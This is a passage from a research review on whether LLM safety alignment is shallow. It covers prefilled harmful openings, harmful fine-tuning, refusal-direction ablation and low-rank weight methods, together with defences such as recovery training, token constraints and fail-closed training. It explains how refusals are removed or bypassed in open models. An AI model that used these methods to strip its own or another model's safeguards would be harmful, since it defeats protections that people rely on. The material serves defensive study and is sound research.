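The third row is the product of the first two. Both safety-trained models would look safe on an ordinary test. But if something forces the first word to be compliant, the shallow model gives a harmful reply 90 per cent of the time and the deep one 10 per cent. D measures only the size of a change, so researchers still have to test whether the change made the model safer.

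### The opening words of Llama 2 and Gemma

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models, D was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Llama 2's chat model also began 96.1 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting a base model's reply with a refusal is almost enough to make the model look safe. When the researchers began replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for the Gemma base model. Both models had presumably learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal continues as one.

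Conversely, when a reply already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0 per cent.

Fine-tuning exposed the same weakness in the first few tokens. When the researchers trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. These tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. Fine-tuning on SAMSum, an ordinary dataset, had a similar effect, with the ASR reaching 22.1 per cent within ten updates and only 25.5 per cent after more than 600. The chat model tends to open with a friendly preamble, while SAMSum's answers begin at once, so the first tokens again produce large updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that these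 updates also change how the model begins its refusals. That would fit the finding by Bach and colleagues that examples with large gradients, which often had short answers, did the most damage to safety.

Ordinary safety data provides little training signal for changing a model's replies beyond the opening. People who write safe replies don't begin with a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets partway through a harmful answer, so the grader rarely has a chance to penalise it there.

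Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the training formula. A model tends to continue a reply the way it began, so after the first words of a refusal, the base model already expects the remaining tokens and learns little from them. Their proof assumes that these later tokens have a probability close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability climbed steeply after the first positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5. By the 1 − p rule, a token with that probability still has half the maximum effect on training. Much of that effect probably goes into choosing between equivalent phrasings, but the proof still overstates how completely learning stops.

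### What 256 examples of another kind achieved

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama 2's safety training with what they call safety recovery examples, which contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests and went through them ten times. In half the cases they left out the harmful beginning, and in the rest it was between 1 and 100 tokens long. They mixed in ordinary requests with the chat model's own answers so that it would stay helpful. These are the ASRs:

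| Removal attempt | Llama 2 chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful beginning of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful beginning of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampled replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |

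After safety training on about 100,000 samples, Meta's model was still highly vulnerable when an answer began with harmful text. Training on 256 requests of a different kind removed nearly all of that vulnerability and made the model only slightly less helpful. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, a grader preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent before the extra training.

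The number of requests understates the training, because a new beginning on each pass could turn 256 requests into as many as 2,560 different examples. The recovery examples also came on top of Meta's safety training, so they are no evidence that 256 requests could replace it. But amount alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers repeated the training with the same requests and number of passes and changed only the maximum length of the harmful beginnings:

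| Longest beginning in training | ASR with 5 tokens | ASR with 40 tokens | ASR with 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

When the harmful beginnings used in training were at most five tokens long, the model learned to recover from short ones but was still weak against long ones. With the number of requests held constant, where the refusals started therefore mattered a great deal.

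The evidence on fine-tuning is less clear. There was no comparison model trained on 256 additional ordinary refusals, and the ordinary requests in the mixture may have contributed to the benefit. After harmful fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful replies to more than half the test requests.

The protection weakens when the harmful beginning is much longer than those in the training data. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had received this kind of training and tested it on harmful beginnings of 500 tokens. It refused to continue in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3 per cent for the ordinary chat model. Many-shot jailbreaking may be similar, because protection against it also seemed to extend little beyond the longest prompts in the training data.

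### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The other remedy from Qi and colleagues adds no safety data. It changes the later fine-tuning so that the first tokens can't move far from the original model's. At each position, the method multiplies the usual gradient by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = ln p_aligned − ln p_now

Here p_aligned is the probability that the original chat model gives to the training token, and p_now is its current probability. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. β sets how fast the weight shrinks, and is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 at positions 2 to 5 and about 0.89 at later positions.

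With this constraint, which is strong on the opening tokens and weak on the rest, the attack success rate after training on 100 harmful examples was 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9 for Llama 2, and 1.9 instead of 81.6 for Gemma. When the weak setting was applied to every token, Llama 2's attack success rate was 86.2 per cent. Applying the strong setting to every token kept Llama 2 safe, but its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 2.1 per cent instead of 41.7. Concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens was therefore an efficient way to protect the model.

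The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, and this warmup accounts for most of the benefit on ordinary data. On SAMSum, warmup alone cut the ASR from 23.4 to 3.8 per cent, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1 per cent. On harmful examples, the constraint alone lowered the ASR to 29.1 per cent, and warmup alone had no effect.

Newer models proved harder to protect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, introduced a method called PACT, which protects particular words wherever they occur in a reply. They compared a Qwen2.5 chat model with its base model and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in replies to harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens. The researchers fine-tuned models on 4,500 ordinary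 and 500 harmful examples and measured the ASR:

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, mathematics | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, mathematics | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The first-token constraint did much worse here than in the original study, though the training data and method also differed. PACT tries to preserve the probabilities of a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the chat model. Partway through a harmful training example, even this copy loses its tendency to refuse, so PACT also uses the probabilities the copy gives without the user's request in its input. This change produced PACT's largest gain, and in one test it lowered the attack success rate from 51.5 to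 10.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that safety depends on this small set of words, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they made the 50 tokens more likely, a Qwen2.5 model's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. Blocking the tokens raised the ASR only from 33.5 to 41.5 per cent, so the model could still give most of its safe replies without them. The model was probably the base version, since the chat version had an ASR of 3 per cent on the same benchmark.

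Like mixing in safety examples, the first-token constraint and PACT work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates.

### What the model still registers

A small D late in a reply means that two models choose similar words there, but the safety-trained model may still represent the harm internally. Zhang and colleagues tested this in several model families. Partway through a harmful answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at that marker. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, and it still worked 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer. Activity at the last word of the answer was consistently less predictive.

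The classifier was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled samples, so its accuracy shows that information about harm is present, but not that the model uses it or that safety training put it there. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it needed no classifier. When the researchers inserted the same marker and let the model continue, many models refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after a harmful beginning of 100 tokens, but with the marker it refused over 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 tokens.

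This result also supports part of the shallow account. The marker signals the start of a new reply, which is where the model learned to refuse. The models could still recognise harm deep into a reply, but they mostly acted on that recognition only at the start of one.

An answer format can also keep a model from starting a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that it usually refused when it had to answer in its own words. When they added answer options, the model still gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the word that begins nearly all its refusals. Telling the model to reply with a single letter cut this to about 0.05. The model then answered correctly about as often as on questions that it never refused, so its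 safety training had left the knowledge in place.

The letter occupied the space where a refusal would begin, and Llama's internal activity also looked more like its activity on harmless requests, measured along the refusal direction that the next section explains. When the researchers switched off ten components that push the model towards a letter, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random components had almost no effect. The recovery was only partial, and it did not occur in the Qwen3 model they also tested. Still, it suggests that the format interferes with refusal before the model writes anything, which comparing output words can't reveal.

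*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models but doesn't establish that post-training affects only style or that safety is a filter added on top.

### More of the same data

The token depth of safety training also depends on how a developer uses the data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to retrain three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards had already been removed. The training data was about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Standard DPO presented the pairs in random order. Their method, Staged-Competence, presented them from easy to hard in three stages and compared the model in each stage with the model produced by the previous stage. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer before retraining was already closer to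 the safe reply than to the unsafe one.

They measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became:

suppression at t = ln p_before − ln p_after

Total suppression over the reply was about three times as large with Staged-Competence as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, which makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Even standard DPO therefore had a considerable effect well past the opening, perhaps because its training pairs contain whole unsafe replies and it trains against every token in them.

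When a reply began with 20 tokens of harmful text, the Qwen3 model trained with standard DPO continued harmfully 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 23.5 per cent for Staged-Competence. The rate fell less for the Llama and Yi models, from 41.6 to 29.1 per cent and from 34.2 to 15.3 per cent respectively. How well a model suppresses fixed harmful examples is an imperfect guide to its behaviour, because it can make one harmful text very unlikely and still write another. On ordinary harmful requests, Staged-Competence with three quarters of the data matched or beat standard DPO with all of it in both models tested. With half the data, it did better on Llama 3 and worse on Qwen3. The study did not test whether the deeper training survives later fine-tuning.

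Methods that make a model reason about safety before it answers can also spread the effect of training over more of the reply. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the effect extended across an assessment of the conversation and peaked near the decision that followed.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a preference dataset can contain much less safety training than its size suggests. They used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In the part of HH-RLHF they used, 87.2 per cent of the rejected replies were safe, and only 8 per cent of the pairs passed the filter. Perin and colleagues also took their safety data from HH-RLHF. If the same share applied, their sets of 22,500 and 65,600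 examples contained only about 1,800 and 5,300 clear safety pairs.

More ordinary refusals can help without making safety training deeper. Suppose that in the invented example they cut the shallow model's chance of starting to comply from 1 to 0.01 per cent. Its overall rate of harmful replies would fall from 0.9 to 0.009 per cent, and fine-tuning would have to change the model more before it stopped refusing. This is consistent with the experiments by Perin and Hsiung and their colleagues, in which larger safety sets helped against ordinary fine-tuning. But if the model were given a compliant first word, it would still produce a harmful reply 90 per cent of the time. Harmful fine-tuning can't skip the opening in this way and has to change it, but it does so within a few updates, so a stronger opening may delay it only briefly. None of these studies tested this directly by measuring token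 depth in copies of one model trained on different amounts of ordinary refusals.

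## Is refusal stored in a few internal directions?

Removing one small component of a model's internal activity, a method called ablation, can stop most of its refusals. This finding is solid for open models from 2023 and 2024. One might use it as another argument that safety training is shallow, since refusal seems to depend on that one component. It implies that more safety data would not have protected the model against ablation only if the additional data strengthens the same component. It does not imply that more data would fail to protect against fine-tuning.

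### Directions and rank in two dimensions

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. If there were only two, each list would be a point on a sheet of paper and a direction would be an arrow on that sheet, and the same arithmetic applies to thousands of numbers.

Suppose a model's activations average (5, 4) on harmful requests and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing it by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8). If moving the activations along r changes whether the model refuses, r is a refusal direction. Ablating it means subtracting from every activation x the part that lies along r:

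x′ = x − (x · r) r

For the harmful average, x · r is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2, so x′ is (5, 4) − 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). The harmless average moves to the same point, so the rest of the model can no longer use the difference between the averages. In a real model, harmful and harmless requests may still differ in many other directions.

Rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of arrows, such as the changes that safety training makes to a model. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie on one line, so their rank is 1. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, so their rank is 2. Rank counts even a tiny sideways deviation as a full direction, so researchers often use stable rank instead:

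stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

The singular values s₁, s₂, … measure how far the set extends along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. If they are 10 and 1, the rank is 2 but the stable rank is 1.01. If they are 10 and 10, both the rank and the stable rank are 2.

### Removing a small part

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but answered many of them when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

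Ablation did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

After ablation, the Llama 2 models still often refused when the prompt included Meta's standard safety instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) was 23 per cent for the smallest model and 4 per cent for the largest, compared with 80 and 63 per cent without the instructions. This suggests that ablation had not erased everything these models had learned about refusing, but the instructions offer little protection because someone who has the weights can leave them out.

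Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest part of the weights that mattered for safety but not for general ability. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, removing about 3 per cent of the weights, or about 2.5 per cent of the ranks of the weight matrices, raised the ASR from zero to over 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

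Three per cent of that model is still about 200 million weights, and these were only the safety weights that the researchers could separate from general ability. When they removed the weights most important for safety without sparing those needed for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. Many of the weights a model uses to refuse therefore seem to be ones it also uses for other tasks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) likewise argues that safety has no separate subspace.

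### Six ranks of the weight change

Arditi et al. and Wei et al. removed parts of finished models. Perin et al. tested how much of the change from safety training a model needs to be safe. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's and split the difference into rank-one components, ordered by size. They then added only the largest components to the base model.

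For Llama 2 trained on 65,600 safety examples, the top six ranks of each matrix brought the ASR back to zero. Three were enough for Llama 2 trained on 22,500 examples and for Mistral trained on either amount. These numbers are approximate because the grader is inconsistent. They also apply only to safety before any fine-tuning, so the remaining ranks could still contribute to durability.

The researchers then measured how prominent the top ranks remained after the models trained on school mathematics. Let ΔW be the total change from the base model's weights, and let P(ΔW) be the part of it that lies in the directions of the top ranks from safety training. The share is

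R = ‖P(ΔW)‖ / ‖ΔW‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing R after fine-tuning by R before it gives the proportion of the original share that remains. These are the averages for the top ten ranks:

| Safety examples | R before mathematics | R after mathematics | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 39% |
| 32,800 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 45% |
| 45,000 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 46% |
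| 65,600 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 56% |

Models that retained more of this share generally stayed safer. Perin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning removes safety by counteracting the top ranks, but R can fall even if fine-tuning leaves them untouched. For example, if the safety change measures 3 inside the chosen directions and 4 outside, its total size is 5 and R is 0.6. If fine-tuning then adds a change of 12 in a direction perpendicular to both parts, the total becomes 13 and R falls to 0.23, or 38 per cent of its original value, even though the part inside is still 3. If the original safety change had been twice as large, R would have kept 64 per cent of its value after the same fine-tuning. The models with more safety data had also trained for more steps, so a larger safety change could explain at least some of the pattern in the table.

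A stronger test of the top ranks was to enlarge them without any further training. The method, called low-rank extrapolation or LoX, sets the weights to

W = W_base + ΔW_safety + α P(ΔW_safety)

Setting α to 1.25 made the top six ranks 2.25 times as large. The table shows the ASR for the Llama 2 model trained on 65,600 safety examples after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | Top six ranks enlarged |
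|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Identity shifting | 84% | 42% |

A developer can make this change before releasing a model, so it doesn't need the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model later. In the test with 100 harmful examples, it did far better than mixing in three safety examples, which left the ASR at 57 per cent.

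The protection was uneven, though. The three identity-shifting runs ended with ASRs of 12, 38 and 77 per cent. In the Llama 2 model with only 22,500 safety examples, enlarging the top ranks lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69 to 56 per cent but raised it after identity shifting from 69 to 81 per cent. The enlarged ranks gave no advantage under a more aggressive version of the mathematics training. The researchers did not report results for a similarly strengthened version of the harmful fine-tuning.

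Enlarging the ranks also reduced the model's helpfulness before fine-tuning, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and some of its refusals shrank to a single word, such as "No". At a slightly higher α, it began to write nonsense. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the model saying less.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

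r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with every λ at least zero

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. In two dimensions, this is every arrow between two arrows at right angles. The researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. However, as they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When the researchers ablated one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs in non-linear ways. They therefore searched for directions whose strength stayed the same when they ablated the others, and found several that each affected refusal much more than a random direction did. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating four or more of these together stopped more refusals than ablating the usual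 single direction. All the searches used the same target replies, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

Refusal can be easy to disable even in a model with many refusal directions, if removing one of them is enough. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) provides some evidence for one dominant direction. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and it can weaken refusal as a side effect. The researchers reduced this side effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by removing the refusal component from the direction they added. Treating that component as four or eight directions gave no meaningful safety benefit over treating it as one.

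*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The eleven included refusals of requests that involved harmful content, were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

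Yet steering with any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse between 92 and 100 per cent of the requests it should refuse, and between 93 and 100 per cent of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction produced reminders that the model was not human, while others produced moral objections or short statements of confusion. The refusal rates are so close to the maximum that they could obscure differences in strength, although the researchers report a similar trade-off with weaker steering.

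The directions differed more clearly when ablated. On a test with several kinds of request, ablating any one of Gemma's eleven directions stopped at most 14 per cent of its refusals, while ablating a combined direction based on all eleven kinds of refusal stopped 81 per cent. Ablating the combined direction also stopped 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen and 70 per cent in Llama. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a topic or style.

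Some of their results are hard to reconcile. They report that ablating the direction for general safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of that type, but on the mixed test it stopped only 2 per cent of Gemma's refusals. The shared core reasonably explains the steering results, but the ablation figures are weaker evidence for it.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that stops refusing may still represent a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appeared at the end of the request, and the refusal direction appeared at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreak prompts suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

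*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same separation in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. Along the harm direction, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart, so the two groups hardly overlapped. This direction was about 81 degrees from the refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.16).

These results fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models can detect harm deep into a reply without acting on it. They also suggest that a refusal direction may not capture everything a model has learned about harm. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their directions is unclear, and that the term "refusal direction" describes only what the directions do.

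### Training a model to refuse without its usual direction

If refusal fails when one direction is missing, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. Coalson and Hong (2026) did this in ten rounds in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In each round they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them. The term "fail-closed" comes from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks.

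The training used 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with the model's own refusal, and 4,700 harmless requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, the average attack success rate fell from about 28 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Four other defences averaged between 2.1 and 11.1 per cent, though the difference between this method and the best of them could be due to chance.

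The most informative test of whether the amount of safety data matters compared two versions of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each training round removed all the directions found so far in the first version, but only the latest one in the second, so the second could go back to using the earlier ones. Coalson and Hong then removed all ten directions from each finished model, which raised the attack success rate from zero to 1 per cent in the first version and to 97 per cent in the second. Both versions were trained on the same data, so this large difference came from the training method.

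Other directions might still disable the protected model, because the ten tested were the same ones removed during its training. When the researchers removed refusal directions found by two standard methods, the Llama 3 model's ASR was 0 per cent with one method and 17 per cent with the other, compared with 92 and 93 per cent before the training.

A model can have several refusal directions and still depend heavily on the opening of its reply, which means its safety training is not deep in the sense of the previous section. When a reply began with the first few tokens of a compliant answer, the protected Llama 3 model gave a harmful reply in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. The rate was at most 5.5 per cent for the protected Qwen2.5 model and both protected Gemma models.

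Coalson and Hong tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had trained on safety recovery examples, which teach a model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. A type of jailbreak prompt that scrambles the request still worked 82 per cent of the time, and it reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96 per cent. Restoring that activity cut the jailbreak's success rate to zero, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80 per cent. In this model, the jailbreak worked by suppressing the refusal direction.

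Fail-closed training made the models answer fewer harmless requests that sounded suspicious. The share they answered fell from 72 to 46 per cent in Llama 2 and from 100 to 76 per cent in the larger Gemma model, but only from 98 to 92 per cent in Llama 3. The method also worked on Granite 4.1, a newer IBM model, where the average ASR fell from 46.0 to 1.9 per cent. Coalson and Hong tested the method against jailbreak prompts and ablation but not later fine-tuning, and they did not test models trained to reason before answering.

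### Control without containment

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that refusal in many open models depends on a small component, but this doesn't mean that refusal is contained in it. Pulling a house's main fuse turns off every light, even though the wiring and bulbs are elsewhere. Similarly, a model may use a large part of its network to recognise a harmful request and compose a refusal, then pass the decision through that component.

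Wei and colleagues tested whether a model stays safe through fine-tuning if the weights most important for safety cannot change. They froze those weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset.

| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
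| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so these rates probably overstate how harmful the models became. Even so, freezing nearly half the weights made no difference after 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. If so, the part of the model that refusal depends on may not determine how well refusal survives further training.

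It is still fair to call such alignment shallow if someone can disable an open-weight model's refusals with one ablation. But the label describes only how refusal fails under that kind of attempt. The model may still have learned a lot about harm, and other ways of removing its alignment may be harder.

### What low rank says about the amount of data

A low-rank change can come from a great deal of data. If 1,000 training examples each push a model one unit in the same direction, the stable rank of their changes is 1, the same as for a single example. Adding ten examples that push one unit in a perpendicular direction raises it only to 1.01. Replacing half of the original 1,000 with such examples instead raises it to 2. Stable rank depends on how the changes are spread across directions, so we can't tell from a low value whether a developer used a thousand examples or a million.

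Perin and colleagues' table of top-rank shares shows something similar in practice. Before fine-tuning, the share of the change in the top ten ranks ranged from 0.39 to 0.47, with no steady trend as safety examples increased from 22,500 to 65,600. Even so, the model with the most safety data was the safest after training on mathematics. The number of ranks needed to restore safety rose with more data in Llama 2 but not in Mistral, so more data of the same kind did not reliably spread the change over more directions.

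More data could still produce a larger change along the same direction, and the size of that change matters differently for fine-tuning and ablation. Fine-tuning reverses the change through many small updates, so a larger change can take longer to undo. The extrapolation experiment supports this, since enlarging six existing ranks made harmful fine-tuning much less effective.

Ablation removes the whole component along a direction, whatever its size. In the two-dimensional example, suppose more safety data moved the harmful average twice as far from the harmless one, from (5, 4) to (8, 8). Then x · r would be 11.2, and x′ would be (8, 8) − 11.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96), the same as without the additional data.

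If more safety data only strengthens the same refusal direction, it should not protect against removal of that direction. The Llama 2 chat models fit this prediction, because ablation worked on them despite a safety set of about 100,000 samples. But nobody in these studies ablated copies of one model trained on different amounts of safety data, so the prediction has not been tested directly.

Part of the refusal direction may not come from safety data. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Safety training may therefore amplify an existing mechanism. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with similar openings tends to keep the change close to a single direction, so whether more data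 helps against ablation may depend on how much the refusals differ.

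## Does variety matter more than quantity?

Making safety data more varied can make alignment harder to remove than adding more examples would, but only for some kinds of variety and some removal attempts. In several small models, ablation worked less well after training on longer refusals or refusals with more varied wording. Covering more kinds of harm also helped, as did using safety data that differed more from the data someone later used for fine-tuning. But these gains were usually modest, and adding examples often helped as much.

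### From repeated openings to one direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets traces the single refusal direction back to how refusals begin. A model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it favours tokens whose vectors match the activations in its last layer. When a training example teaches it to start a refusal with token r, training pushes those activations along

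w_r − Σ p(v) w_v

Here w_r is the vector for r. The sum is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by the probability p(v) that the model currently gives each token v. If a thousand refusals all start with "I", the same w_r appears in all thousand pushes, so they point in similar directions unless the average cancels much of w_r.

Labunets checked whether such pushes resemble the refusal direction in OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. For each of 60 harmful requests, Labunets trained the model for one tiny step on a refusal and measured how the activations in a middle layer moved. On average, they moved along the refusal direction, whereas a step on random English words moved them the opposite way. The movements had a stable rank of only 1 to 3, meaning they were concentrated in a few directions. Their main axis had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction,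 so the match was only partial.

### Counting the openings

How concentrated the pushes are depends on how often the commonest opening occurs. Imagine a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each token, where a 1 marks the refusal's first token and every other entry is 0. Labunets proved that

stable rank of the table = 1 / share of the commonest opening

Each refusal has only one first token, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values in the stable-rank formula are the numbers of refusals with each opening. For 80 refusals, they add up to 80:

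| Openings | Refusals with the commonest opening | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 the same | 80 | 80/80 = 1 |
| 16 openings, equally common | 5 | 80/5 = 16 |
| Half the same, the other 40 all different | 40 | 80/40 = 2 |

The last row has 41 different openings but a stable rank of only 2, because half the refusals push the same way. Adding a few unusual refusals or more of the same to a uniform dataset changes little, as with the identical pushes in the previous section. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with one of two phrases starting with "I". If the refusals in its training data were as uniform, their stable rank was at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

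The lemma describes only the target words, but what the model learns also depends on its current predictions and its other layers. Labunets paired 80 harmful requests with refusals that used 1 to 16 different openings and measured the gradients in a middle layer. The gradients' stable rank rose with the number of openings but ranged from half to nearly twice the value for the target words, so training on 16 openings doesn't give a model 16 refusal directions.

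### A controlled test with forty questions

To test whether varied openings protect against ablation, Labunets trained five versions of OLMo 2 to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model would normally answer. The versions' refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each about equally often. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60 per cent of the questions, so that all five had about the same refusal rate before ablation, and then removed the refusal direction from each.

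With more openings, the models' activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation stopped fewer refusals. The largest drop in the refusal rate during training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

The amount of training mattered too. In both these runs, ablation did the most damage around the time the model first learned to refuse, and less after further training on the same examples. In the OLMo 2 versions released after successive training stages, however, ablation stopped more refusals after the later stages than after supervised fine-tuning. Those stages differed in method and data as well as amount, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

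The test is a good reason to try varied openings on larger models, but it covers only one small model and one form of ablation. Labunets removed a single direction, and removing several might still disable the varied refusals. The theory covers only the first token of supervised training, not DPO or reinforcement learning. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Longer refusals that explain themselves

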